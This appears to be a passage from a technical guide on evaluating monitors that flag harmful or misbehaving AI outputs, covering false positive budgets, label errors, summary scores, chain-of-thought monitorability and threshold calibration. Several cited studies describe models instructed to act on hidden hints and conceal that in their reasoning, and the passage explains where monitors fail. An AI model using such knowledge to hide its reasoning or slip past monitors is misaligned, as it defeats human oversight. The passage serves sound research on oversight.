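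Flags on refused requests can still be useful if they lead staff to examine the account of someone who is likely to try again. But an evaluator who wants to know how much harm a monitor prevents should first run the protected model on the harmful prompts, then report the monitor's catch rate on the prompts the model answers. Tests of agent monitors have a similar problem with transcripts in which the agent refuses the harmful task.

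Catch rates also vary with the type of request. Addagada's monitor caught 87% of the standard requests in HarmBench but only 18% of those that come with a passage of background text. An overall catch rate for HarmBench would depend on how many of each type the evaluator included.

### Wrong labels

People often disagree about whether a prompt is harmful. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of the 1,725 prompt-response pairs in a test set. The labelers agreed only moderately on whether the prompts were harmful, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used the majority label and manually checked the items where GPT-4 disagreed with it.

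*HaloGuard 1.0* re-examined 1,420 of its guards' apparent errors. The developers judged that 77% of the supposed misses were harmless prompts with the wrong label, such as a request for a joke about men, while only 3% of the supposed false alarms were harmful. Correcting the labels cut the smaller guard's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. The developers applied their own safety policy, so the corrected miss rate is less trustworthy than one from independent reviewers.

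Wrong labels matter most when the false positive budget is small. If 1% of the cases labeled benign are harmful, a perfect monitor will seem to have a false positive rate of 1%, five times the 0.2% budget in the earlier example. Someone should therefore read every case labeled benign that a monitor flags before counting it as a mistake. Any corrected label should apply to all the monitors being compared, so that the comparison is fair.

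### How many cases

Suppose a monitor flags none of *n* benign cases. If its true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of this is (1 − *f*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*fn*). This chance falls to 5% when *fn* is about 3, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3/*n*. The table applies this rule to the company with a million exchanges a day, whose staff can review 2,000.

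| Benign cases, none flagged | Upper bound on false positive rate | False alarms a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The second row is the size of the safe half of XSTest, so even zero false positives there could not show that a monitor fits the company's budget. Addagada reports zero false positives on 208 benign requests to agents. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could be as high as 1.4%, seven times the budget. Addagada's slightly different method gives an upper limit of 1.8%.

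A test of 3,000 cases can show that a monitor's flag rate is at most 0.1% only if the monitor flags none of them, and a monitor that meets this target may still flag a few. If its true rate is 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of flagging none. A single flag raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases, so the evaluator would need about 4,700 cases to show a rate of at most 0.1%. In 10,000 cases, the same monitor would flag about five, which gives an upper bound just above 0.1%.

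A small set of benign prompts is enough to detect gross over-flagging. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 26 of 100 benign prompts went unanswered with a guard model in place. The 95% interval is wide, from 18% to 35%, but even 18% is far too high for most uses.

Small benign sets are poorly suited to setting a threshold. With 100 benign cases, a threshold that flags 1% of them is the score of the highest-scoring case, so a different sample could give a quite different threshold. The true false positive rate at such a threshold has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.03% and 3.6%. With 10,000 cases, as in Karne's study, the threshold is the hundredth-highest score, and the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. That range accounts only for random sampling from one source, which is why the same thresholds could flag up to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS.

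All of these figures assume independent cases. Thirty rewordings of each of 100 prompts make 3,000 test cases, but a monitor that wrongly flags one version of a prompt will probably flag others too, so the evaluator may learn little more than from the original 100. Karne removed duplicate prompts from the WildChat pool for a similar reason, and evaluators who use templates or translations should count the underlying prompts.

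The harmful side usually needs fewer cases, because a catch rate of 80% or 90% doesn't have to be measured as precisely as a false positive rate near 0.1%. But a small set still leaves a wide interval. Addagada's monitor caught 92% of 50 prompts from SimpleSafetyTests, with an interval from 81% to 97%. That benchmark has only 20 prompts for each area of harm, and a monitor that catches all 20 could still miss up to 14% of similar requests.

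## Choosing a summary score

Papers that compare many monitors usually rank them by a single number. Most of these numbers account for false alarms, but that doesn't guarantee a bad score for a monitor that flags everything. Before relying on a score, a reader can work out what such a monitor would get on the same test.

### What flagging everything earns

The table gives the answer for nine common scores at four base rates. As before, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false positive rate. The usual symbol for the base rate in papers on these scores is π.

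| Score | Definition | 0.1% | 8% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all cases the monitor gets right | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Recall | *c* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and *c* | 0.002 | 0.148 | 0.667 | 0.947 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of *c* and 1 − *f* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Youden's J | *c* − *f* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | correlation between flags and correct labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
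| AUROC | chance that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | precision averaged over all catch rates | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| g-mean² | *c* × (1 − *f*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A monitor that flags everything is right about every harmful case and wrong about every benign one, so its accuracy equals the base rate, the share of cases that are harmful. A monitor that flags nothing is right only about the benign cases, which makes it 99.9% accurate when 0.1% of cases are harmful. High accuracy therefore means little on a test where one kind of case is much more common than the other.

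If *P* is precision, the formula for F1 is

F1 = 2*Pc* / (*P* + *c*)

For a flag-everything monitor, *c* is 1 and *P* is π, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

If a share π of cases is harmful, a monitor that flags a random share *q* of all cases gets an F1 of 2π*q* / (π + *q*). This rises with *q*, so a monitor that can't distinguish harmful cases from benign ones gets its best F1, 2π / (1 + π), by flagging everything. A higher F1 therefore shows that a monitor discriminates at least a little, unless the score is due to chance. A monitor that discriminates can still score below that level, for example if it makes no false alarms but misses many harmful cases.

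When most test cases are harmful, a monitor that flags everything can get a higher F1 than a good monitor. Suppose a good monitor catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 1% of benign ones. On a test where 90% of cases are harmful, its F1 is 0.9468, while a monitor that flags everything gets 0.9474.

Balanced accuracy, Youden's J and the Matthews correlation each have a fixed value for degenerate monitors, whatever share of cases they flag. (For a monitor that flags everything or nothing, the Matthews formula gives 0/0, which is usually treated as 0.) Balanced accuracy and J don't change with the base rate, but the Matthews correlation does. For the monitor that flags 90% of harmful cases and 1% of harmless ones, the Matthews correlation is 0.89 on a balanced test but 0.27 when 0.1% of cases are harmful.

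AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve evaluate a monitor's scores, not its flags. The table assumes that the flag-everything monitor gives every case the same score. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 may still flag everything if its threshold is too low. AUROC can also be misleading about performance at low false positive rates, because most of the area comes from thresholds at which the monitor would exceed any budget.

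An uninformative monitor's area under the precision-recall curve equals the base rate π, the share of cases that are harmful, so an area of 0.9 could be excellent or worthless depending on π. The area also depends on how evaluators calculate it. Some add an artificial starting point, with a precision of 1 and a catch rate of 0, and join it to the curve with a straight line. A monitor that gives every case the same score then gets an area of (1 + π) / 2, which is about 0.5 even if only 0.1% of cases are harmful.

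### F1 on a balanced test

*PreAct-Bench* shows how F1 can distort a published ranking. Each case is a plan of five to ten steps, and the monitor sees only the early ones, which look harmless even when the plan is unethical. In one plan, a professor sets up a grading process that looks fair but gives the professor control of the final review, then uses that review to raise the marks of chosen students. Only 3 of 15 models recognised where the early steps were leading.

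Half of the plans are unethical, so a monitor that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.667, which beats 11 of the 19 automated monitors in the comparison. Two small language models, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, average exactly 0.667 over the benchmark's five subject areas. They rank above GPT-4o (0.613) and all three guard models, the best of which scores 0.261.

The two models may not have flagged everything, because other combinations of miss rate and false-alarm rate also give an F1 of 0.667. A monitor that catches half of the unethical plans and never raises a false alarm would get the same score on this test. A reader needs the miss rates in the paper's appendix to tell such a monitor from one that flags everything.

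The appendix results show that Gemma3-4B flagged practically every plan, ethical or unethical, in four of the five areas. It missed at most 0.5% of the unethical plans in those areas, and its precision at a base rate of 8% was also 8%. In the fifth area, daily life, the appendix lists a miss rate of 62%, which is incompatible with the F1 of 0.664 in the main results.

The figures for Qwen3-0.6B conflict in every area. The appendix lists miss rates of about three-quarters, but a monitor that misses that much can't have an F1 above 0.43, even with no false alarms, so we can't tell whether this model flagged everything. Its listed precision is 7% to 8% at a base rate of 8%, so if the appendix is right, its flags were close to random. GPT-4o, which ranks below both small models, missed 50% to 71% of the unethical plans but raised no false alarms in four of the five areas.

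F1 was also a weak check on the human volunteers who judged the same plans. *PreAct-Bench* excluded anyone with an F1 below 0.3, but someone who called every plan unethical would have scored 0.667 and stayed in. On a balanced test, that rule can only exclude people who miss about two-thirds or more of the unethical plans. The weak check probably didn't affect the main human result, since the remaining volunteers averaged 0.907, far above the 0.667 for flagging everything.

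### The same monitors at a base rate of 8%

*PreAct-Bench* also calculates each monitor's precision at a base rate of 8%. This is roughly the share of malicious queries in collections of real chatbot traffic, which the paper uses as the closest available proxy for how often agents misbehave. The table adds the F1 calculated from this precision and each monitor's miss rate.

| Monitor | F1 on the balanced test | Missed | Precision at 8% | F1 at 8% |
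|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 14% | 35% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 31% | 100% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 0.796 | 27% | 89% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 0.727 | 32% | 45% | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.455 | 62% | 90% | 0.53 |
| Flags everything | 0.667 | 0% | 8% | 0.15 |

When the share of unethical plans falls from half to 8%, Gemma3-27B goes from the highest F1 of the five real monitors to the lowest. Its miss rate and precision imply that it flags about 14% of ethical plans. These false flags have little effect on its F1 when half the plans are unethical, but at 8% they make up two-thirds of its flags. A reader also shouldn't dismiss a monitor just because it scores below the flag-everything value on a balanced test. gpt-oss-120b scores well below that value of 0.667, but at a base rate of 8% its F1 is more than three times that of a flag-everything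 monitor.

The base rate also affects one of the paper's main findings, that letting a model reason before its verdict makes it a worse monitor. On academic plans, reasoning lowered the F1 of Qwen3-8B from 0.849 to 0.777. Its miss rate rose from 20% to 40%, but its precision at a base rate of 8% rose from 45% to 100%. At that base rate, reasoning therefore raises F1 from 0.58 to 0.75. The finding holds up better for the larger Qwen3-30B. Reasoning made it miss more unethical plans in all five areas and lowered its precision in four.

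Setting separate limits for missed cases and precision avoids much of this problem. *PreAct-Bench* counts a monitor as informative only if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70% at a base rate of 8%. A monitor that flags everything fails the precision requirement, as does Gemma3-27B. None of the seven monitors compared meets both requirements.

### g-mean² and the readability of reasoning

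F1 causes a different problem when researchers compare monitored models instead of monitors. **Chain-of-thought monitorability** is how well a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) lets a monitor detect the model's misbehaviour. Researchers want to measure this separately from how often the model misbehaves, but F1 depends on both.

The post *CoT monitorability* describes five hypothetical models whose reasoning is equally easy to read. For each, the monitor correctly classifies 99% of misbehaving responses and 99% of the others. If a model misbehaves 90% of the time, the monitor's F1 is 0.99. If it misbehaves 1% of the time, the F1 is 0.66 (the post gives 0.33, but its formula yields 0.66). The best-behaved model therefore looks the hardest to monitor, even though the monitor is equally accurate on all five.

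Melody Guan and colleagues proposed g-mean² in 2025 to avoid this. In its simple form, it is the catch rate multiplied by the true negative rate:

g-mean² = *c* × (1 − *f*)

The name comes from the geometric mean, which is the square root of this product. Like the two rates, g-mean² doesn't depend on how often the model misbehaves, so all five imaginary models get 0.98.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, used the simple form to study how training changes monitorability. They trained two small models with reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and measured how well a monitor could tell from the models' reasoning when a planted hint had influenced an answer. When they added instruction-following training after training on mathematics, code and science, the peak average g-mean² rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.42 to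 0.57 for the other. Such a rise can come from more correct flags, fewer false alarms or both, so readers need both rates to know what improved.

### Limits of the simple form

A monitor that always or never flags has a g-mean² of 0, but a random monitor does better. If it flags a share *q* of cases, its g-mean² is *q*(1 − *q*), which reaches 0.25 for a coin flip. The formula can also be written as

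g-mean² = J + *f*(1 − *c*)

Here J is Youden's J, which is 0 for any degenerate monitor. The second term is the false positive rate multiplied by the miss rate, so it is largest when a monitor makes many mistakes of both kinds. A g-mean² of 0.25 or less could therefore come from a monitor whose flags carry no information.

*CoT monitorability* points out another limit of g-mean². A monitor with a catch rate of 0.64 and a true negative rate of 1.0 has the same g-mean² as one with 0.8 for both. The first misses 36% of misbehaviour, which may be too much where safety is critical. The second misses 20% but flags a fifth of benign cases. For the company with a million exchanges a day, the second monitor would raise about 200,000 false alarms a day, while the first would raise none.

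G-mean² barely changes with differences in the false positive rate that matter a great deal for a review budget. At a catch rate of 90%, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the company's false alarms from about 10,000 a day to 1,000, but it would raise g-mean² only from 0.891 to 0.899. Balanced accuracy and Youden's J are just as insensitive. All three scores are reasonable for comparing how readable different models' reasoning is, but a company choosing a monitor should compare catch rates at its false positive budget.

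### When nobody can label the responses

The simple form requires knowing which responses are misbehaviour, and in many monitorability tests nobody knows. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) added a cue to medical exam questions, such as a claim that most of the reader's colleagues favoured a particular wrong option. If the model then chose that option, the cue might have swayed it, or it might have made the same mistake anyway. The monitor read only the reasoning and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer.

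The intervention form of g-mean² avoids this problem by comparing many runs of the same question with and without the cue. Suppose a model gives the cued answer in 60 of 100 runs with the cue and in 15 of 100 without it. The cue accounts for at least 45 of the 60 cued answers, or 75%, so a good monitor should flag at least that share of them. If it flags 36 of the 60, or 60%, its **minimal-criterion catch rate** is 60% divided by 75%, which is 80%. The rate is capped at 100%, so flagging more than 45 of the 60 doesn't raise it further.

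In symbols, let *p*₁ be the share of runs with the cued answer when the cue is present, *p*₀ the share when it is absent, and *s* the share of cued answers that the monitor flags when the cue is present. Then

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

minimal-criterion catch rate = min(1, *s* / *R*)

The intervention form has two true negative rates. One covers the runs without the cue. The other covers runs where the cue was present but the model gave a different answer. Reasoning from runs without the cue has no reason to mention it, so a monitor can easily pass these runs. Keeping the rates separate means that good results on the easy runs can't hide false alarms on the hard ones. The full score is

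g-mean² = minimal-criterion catch rate × √(true negative rate without the cue × true negative rate with it)

If the two true negative rates in the example are 100% and 81%, the score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything has true negative rates of 0, so its score is 0.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues used this score to test whether training models to reason more briefly makes them harder to monitor. For Qwen3-4B, the tightest length limit cut the score from 0.87 to 0.62 on the medical questions but did not lower it on a test of sycophancy. They averaged the score only over questions where the cue raised the share of cued answers. They used some of the runs to select these questions and the rest to calculate the score, to avoid picking questions by luck.

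### A monitorability score with no false alarms in it

Some papers leave out the true negative rates. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) uses a score from the MonitorBench benchmark that consists only of the minimal-criterion catch rate, so a monitor that flags every response gets a perfect score of 1 on every question.

Wang and colleagues studied models that run their calculations through the same layers several times, which might let them do more reasoning without writing it down. They gave the models hints and told them to hide that they had used the hints. On logic puzzles, the smaller model's score fell from 78% to 42% when the number of passes rose from four to eight. The same monitor judged both versions with the same instructions, so a large change in its false alarms is not the most likely explanation. But the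 score would be the same whether the monitor's flags were accurate or indiscriminate.

They also checked the monitor against two other judge models on the logic puzzles, and all three agreed on over 90% of the cases. This agreement makes the result less likely to depend on one judge's quirks, but it doesn't rule out over-flagging, since three monitors that flag everything would always agree.

### An upper bound on the causal catch rate

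Even with the true negative rates included, the minimal-criterion catch rate can make a monitor look better than it is. Evaluators want to know the **causal catch rate**, the share of cue-caused answers that the monitor flags. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li et al., October 2026) proved that the minimal-criterion catch rate is only an upper bound on the causal catch rate.

In the example, suppose the cue caused exactly 45 of the 60 cued answers, and the model would have given the other 15 anyway. The monitor flagged 36. If all 36 are among the 45, the monitor caught 80% of the answers that the cue caused. But it might have flagged all 15 of the others and only 21 of the 45, for a causal catch rate of 47%. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities. In general, the lower bound is

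max(0, (*s* + *R* − 1) / *R*)

Guan and two co-authors published equivalent bounds on October 20, which Fu and colleagues say they had derived independently.

The gap between the bounds is widest when the cue has little effect, and a random monitor can then get an excellent score. Suppose the model gives the cued answer in 50% of runs with the cue and 40% without it, so *R* is 20%. A monitor that flags a random 20% of responses would, on average, have a minimal-criterion catch rate of 100% and two true negative rates of 80%. Its g-mean² would be 0.8, and it would get 1 on the score that Wang and colleagues use, although it catches only 20% of the answers that the cue caused. The lower bound on its causal catch rate is 0.

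Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing cues that point to answers the model rarely gives without them. If the model never gives the answer without the cue, *R* is 1 and the two bounds are equal. Cues that point to wrong options in the medical questions work better for this than cues that point to the correct answer, which a capable model may often find without help. But the lower bound can't replace the true negative rates, because both bounds equal 1 for a monitor that flags everything.

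Fu and colleagues used the bounds to check whether three training methods made models easier to monitor. For each of 27 combinations of training method, model and monitor, they calculated two scores by multiplying each bound by the true negative rate on runs with the cue. The upper-bound score rose in all 27 combinations and the lower-bound score rose in 26, so the overall improvement doesn't depend on which bound they used. But the choice mattered for some individual tasks. When one model solved logic puzzles with hints, training raised the upper-bound score by 12.45 points and lowered the lower-bound score by 6.22.

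### A higher detection rate with no better g-mean²

Detection rates can also suggest a large improvement where g-mean² shows little or none. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested seven reasoning models on four kinds of task. Each prompt contained a nudge, an irrelevant detail that might sway the model's answer. On most tasks, the nudge was a casual aside, such as a remark that an airline had faced criticism over its labour practices. On the multiple-choice task, it was a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to example questions. Another version of each prompt instructed the model to act on the nudge and conceal that it had done so.

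A monitor based on GPT-5 read the reasoning and judged whether the nudge had influenced the answer. The detection rate is the share of swayed answers that the monitor flagged. Duzan and Stickland calculated g-mean² from this detection rate, not the minimal-criterion one, and from both true negative rates. On prompts without a nudge, the monitor was right at least 97% of the time. The table gives its true negative rate on the harder cases, where a nudge was present but didn't change the answer.

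| Task | How the nudge appeared | Detection rate | True negative rate, nudge present | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options | implicit | 16% | 97% | 0.16 |
| | instruction | 62% | 61% | 0.49 |
| Rating essays, candidates, patients or poems | implicit | 57% | 72% | 0.49 |
| | instruction | 68% | 53% | 0.50 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | implicit | 19% | 91% | 0.18 |
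| | instruction | 60% | 75% | 0.52 |
| Writing code | implicit | 93% | 78% | 0.81 |
| | instruction | 94% | not reported | not reported |

Detection rates were higher when the influence came as an instruction than when it was implicit, by 46, 11 and 42 percentage points on the first three tasks. G-mean² rose by 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34, so the advantage nearly disappears on the second task, rating. There, the monitor flagged more of the ratings that the nudge had changed, but it also flagged 47% of those it hadn't, up from 28% with the implicit nudge. Adding enough random flags to the implicit-nudge results to match the higher detection rate would also have raised the false positive rate to about 47%. The comparison is rough because the two versions produced different reasoning, but it suggests that the 11-point gain came from more flagging rather than better discrimination.

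Duzan and Stickland attribute the extra false alarms mostly to the test design. A model that ignores an instruction will often still mention it in its reasoning, and their monitor tends to flag the mention as influence. Such a flag is a mistake if the evaluator wants to know what changed the answer, but staff looking for attempts to manipulate a model might want to see it.

On the two-option task with implicit nudges, the monitor was more than five times as likely to flag a swayed answer as an unswayed one. But it flagged so few of either that its g-mean² was only 0.16, the same score a monitor would get by flagging a random 20% of responses.

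On the coding task, almost every model followed the instruction, which left only 15 cases where the nudge was present but didn't change the answer. The monitor flagged all 15, so its g-mean² would have been 0. With so few cases, the actual true negative rate could be as high as 20%, so Duzan and Stickland left the score out. Using the true negative rate from the implicit version would have given a score of 0.82.

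## Calibrating the threshold and reading the ROC curve at the budget

A company with a false positive budget needs to know a monitor's catch rate at the threshold that keeps false positives within that budget. The ROC curve shows this rate, but the area under the curve can be high even when the rate is low. The measured rate will hold for new traffic only if the evaluator sets the threshold on different cases from the ones used to measure the rate.

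### Tracing the curve

Suppose a monitor gives three harmful cases scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four benign ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the threshold is above 0.9, the monitor flags nothing, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner, where both rates are 0. As the evaluator lowers the threshold, each newly flagged harmful case moves the curve up by a third, and each newly flagged benign case moves it right by a quarter. The curve goes up twice, right once, up again, and then right three times to the top right corner, where the monitor flags everything.

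Each step to the right represents one benign case and adds a strip of area whose height is the share of harmful cases that score higher than it. The total area, the AUROC, is therefore the share of harmful-benign pairs in which the harmful case scores higher. Here that is 11 of 12 pairs, or 0.92.

If the scores are random, every threshold flags the same share of harmful and benign cases on average, so the ROC curve follows the diagonal and the catch rate equals the budget. At a budget of 0.2%, such a monitor catches 0.2% of harmful cases, so a catch rate of 10%, which may sound poor, is fifty times the rate expected by chance.

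### The best catch rate within a budget

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed fixing the false positive rate first and then looking for the highest catch rate. With a budget of α, the problem is to

maximise *c*, subject to *f* ≤ α

A monitor that flags everything has an *f* of 1, so any budget below 100% rules it out regardless of its catch rate.

Neyman and Pearson also proved that the best rule flags the cases with the highest **likelihood ratios** until it reaches the budget. The likelihood ratio for a kind of case is how many times more common that kind is among harmful cases than among benign ones. Suppose that 20% of harmful transcripts and 0.1% of benign ones delete a log file, a ratio of 200, while 30% of harmful transcripts and 1% of benign ones download a script, a ratio of 30, and that no transcript does both. With a budget of 0.1%, a monitor could flag every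 transcript that deletes a log file and catch 20% of harmful transcripts. If it flagged downloads instead, it could flag only a tenth of them and would catch 3% of harmful transcripts.

Nobody knows the true ratios for real transcripts. But a monitor's scores only need to rank cases in the same order as the ratios would, so a score can work well even if it isn't an accurate probability of harm.

### A high AUROC with a low catch rate

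AUROC averages the catch rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and a budget of 0.2% covers only 1/500 of that range.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Assume that benign scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that harmful scores have the same spread but a mean of *d*. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one is then normal too, with a mean of *d* and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

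AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal value is below *x*. For an AUROC of 0.95, *d*/√2 must be 1.645, so *d* is 2.326.

The catch rate depends on the threshold *t*. Harmful scores exceed it with probability

catch rate = Φ(*d* − *t*)

For a false positive rate of 1%, *t* must be 2.326, because 1% of standard normal values are higher than that. This equals the mean of the harmful scores, so the monitor catches half of the harmful cases. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, *t* must be 3.090, which is 0.764 above the harmful mean, so the monitor catches only 22% of the harmful cases. The next table gives results for other values of AUROC.

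| AUROC | Catch rate at 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 83% | 58% |

A reader can't use this table to convert a published AUROC, because real scores rarely have equal spreads. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for unequal spreads, which divides the gap between the means by the square root of the summed variances. If the harmful scores have twice the spread of the benign ones, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 62% of harmful cases at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With half the spread, it catches 0.6%.

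*Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* points out that AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate, and that its standard error shrinks as the sample grows. These are good reasons to use it early in development, when nobody has set a budget and the test set is too small to measure a rate of 0.1%.

### How research on membership inference changed its metric

Privacy researchers faced the same problem several years ago. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether an example, such as a patient's record, was in a model's training data. Like a monitor, the attack gives each example a score and applies a threshold. A false positive is an example that the attack wrongly identifies as training data.

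Most papers used to report an attack's AUROC or its accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed how much these figures could leave out. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and kept another 25,000 as non-members. They then ran a well-known attack that guesses a picture was in the training data if the model's loss (its error on that picture) is low.

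The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%, better than the 50% expected by chance. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every picture was a non-member. The attack could identify some pictures that were not in the training data, but it couldn't confidently identify any that were. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members, and it did no better than chance at any rate below 20%.

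Carlini and colleagues compared two imaginary attacks to explain why average accuracy is the wrong measure. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

The ranking of real attacks changed too. Four earlier attacks had balanced accuracies between 59.4% and 59.6% on these pictures, but caught only 0% to 0.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An attack by Long and colleagues had an accuracy of only 53.5% but caught 2.2%. It looks for unusual examples and makes no confident guesses about the rest. Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA, caught 8.4%. It estimates the likelihood ratio by training many models with and without the example in question.

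They recommended plotting ROC curves with logarithmic scales on both axes. On an ordinary plot, all false positive rates below 0.1% share a thousandth of the width, which is too narrow to read. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 0.01% to 0.1% gets as much width as the range from 10% to 100%. Random scores still give a diagonal line, so it is easy to see where an attack stops being better than chance. As an optional summary, they suggested the catch rate at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

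**Partial AUROC**, another way to focus on low false positive rates, is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate. Dividing it by that rate gives the average catch rate over the range. With equal-variance normal scores and a full AUROC of 0.95, the average up to a false positive rate of 1% is 0.375. Random scores, or the same score for every case, would give 0.005. Some software rescales the result so that chance is 0.5, which would turn 0.375 into 0.69, so researchers should specify which version they use. Partial AUROC averages over rates well below the budget, so a company that has chosen its budget learns more from the catch rate at that budget.

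The field has since reached a consensus on reporting the catch rate at an extremely low false positive rate, according to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026). AUROC is still reported too, and *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) gives it in the abstract alongside the improvement in catch rate at a 1% false positive rate.

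Jebreel and colleagues object that the new norm ignores the base rate. They want at least 95% of an attack's positive guesses to be right when 10% of candidates are members, which requires a catch rate at least 171 times the false positive rate. LiRA catches 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, which is only 84 times, so 90% of its positive guesses would be right.

Jälkö and colleagues found that the false positive rate at a single threshold can vary widely between examples, which the overall rate does not show. The same could happen with a monitor. A threshold that flags 0.2% of all benign traffic might flag a much larger percentage of a security firm's benign traffic.

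*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the catch rate at a low false positive rate as its main measure for privacy audits. For searches that must miss almost nothing, such as a copyright owner's search for copied works, it adds a second measure that fixes the catch rate at, say, 99.9% and reports the share of non-members that the method clears. This second measure would also suit a lightweight first monitor that passes its flags to a better one.

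### Setting the threshold

An evaluator can set the threshold using benign cases alone, because the budget limits only how many of those the monitor flags. These cases should come from ordinary traffic and should not have been used to train the monitor or write its prompt. The evaluator runs the monitor on them, sorts the scores, and picks a threshold that flags no more than the budget allows. The evaluator then keeps that threshold fixed, runs the monitor on fresh benign cases and on harmful ones, and reports the false positive and true positive rates, even if the false positive rate is over budget.

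Suppose the company with a million exchanges a day has 10,000 benign cases for calibration and a budget of 0.2%. A threshold that flags 20 of these cases meets the budget on this sample, but the true rate may be over budget if the sample happens to contain unusually few high-scoring cases. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and set a threshold on each so that it flagged at most 5% of the benign cases. The true rate was over 5% for about half of the thresholds. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

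Their solution is a stricter threshold. If the threshold flags *m* of *n* benign calibration cases, and is as low as it can be without flagging another, the chance that the true rate exceeds α is at most

P(*X* ≤ *m*), where *X* is the number of flags in *n* cases if each has probability α

The evaluator chooses the largest *m* for which this chance is acceptable, say 5%. Even *m* = 0 is not strict enough if there are too few cases. The minimum is log(0.05) / log(1 − α), which comes to 59 cases for a budget of 5%, 299 for 1% and 1,497 for 0.2%.

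**Conformal** methods offer a weaker guarantee. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied one called conformal risk control to monitors that read a model's output as it appears. It chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

This keeps the false positive rate within the budget on average over the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn, but the rate for a particular set can still exceed the budget. The next table compares the methods for the company's 10,000 cases.

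| Method | Calibration cases flagged | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the budget on the sample | 20 | 0.21% | 56% |
| Conformal risk control | 19 | 0.20% | 47% |
| 95% confidence, following Tong and colleagues | 12 | 0.13% | 4% |

The extra confidence lowers the catch rate. In the normal model with an AUROC of 0.95, lowering the false positive rate from 0.20% to 0.13% reduces the catch rate from 29% to 25%. That reduction may be worthwhile if going over budget means reviewers fall behind every day. If the company can easily adjust the threshold after a week, the average guarantee is probably enough.

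The choice of method matters more when the calibration set is small. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a detector for groups of software agents that scout a website together, calibrates on 299 benign traffic streams with a target false-positive rate of 1%. The conformal rule sets the threshold at the third-highest score, which leaves a 42% chance that the true rate is above 1%. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 1%, the threshold would have to be the highest score.

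Some developers always set the threshold at the highest benign score. The false positive rate then averages 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of benign cases they have. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined an intrusion detector with such a threshold. When they calibrated it on less of the same day's data, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464, although the model and its test scores stayed the same.

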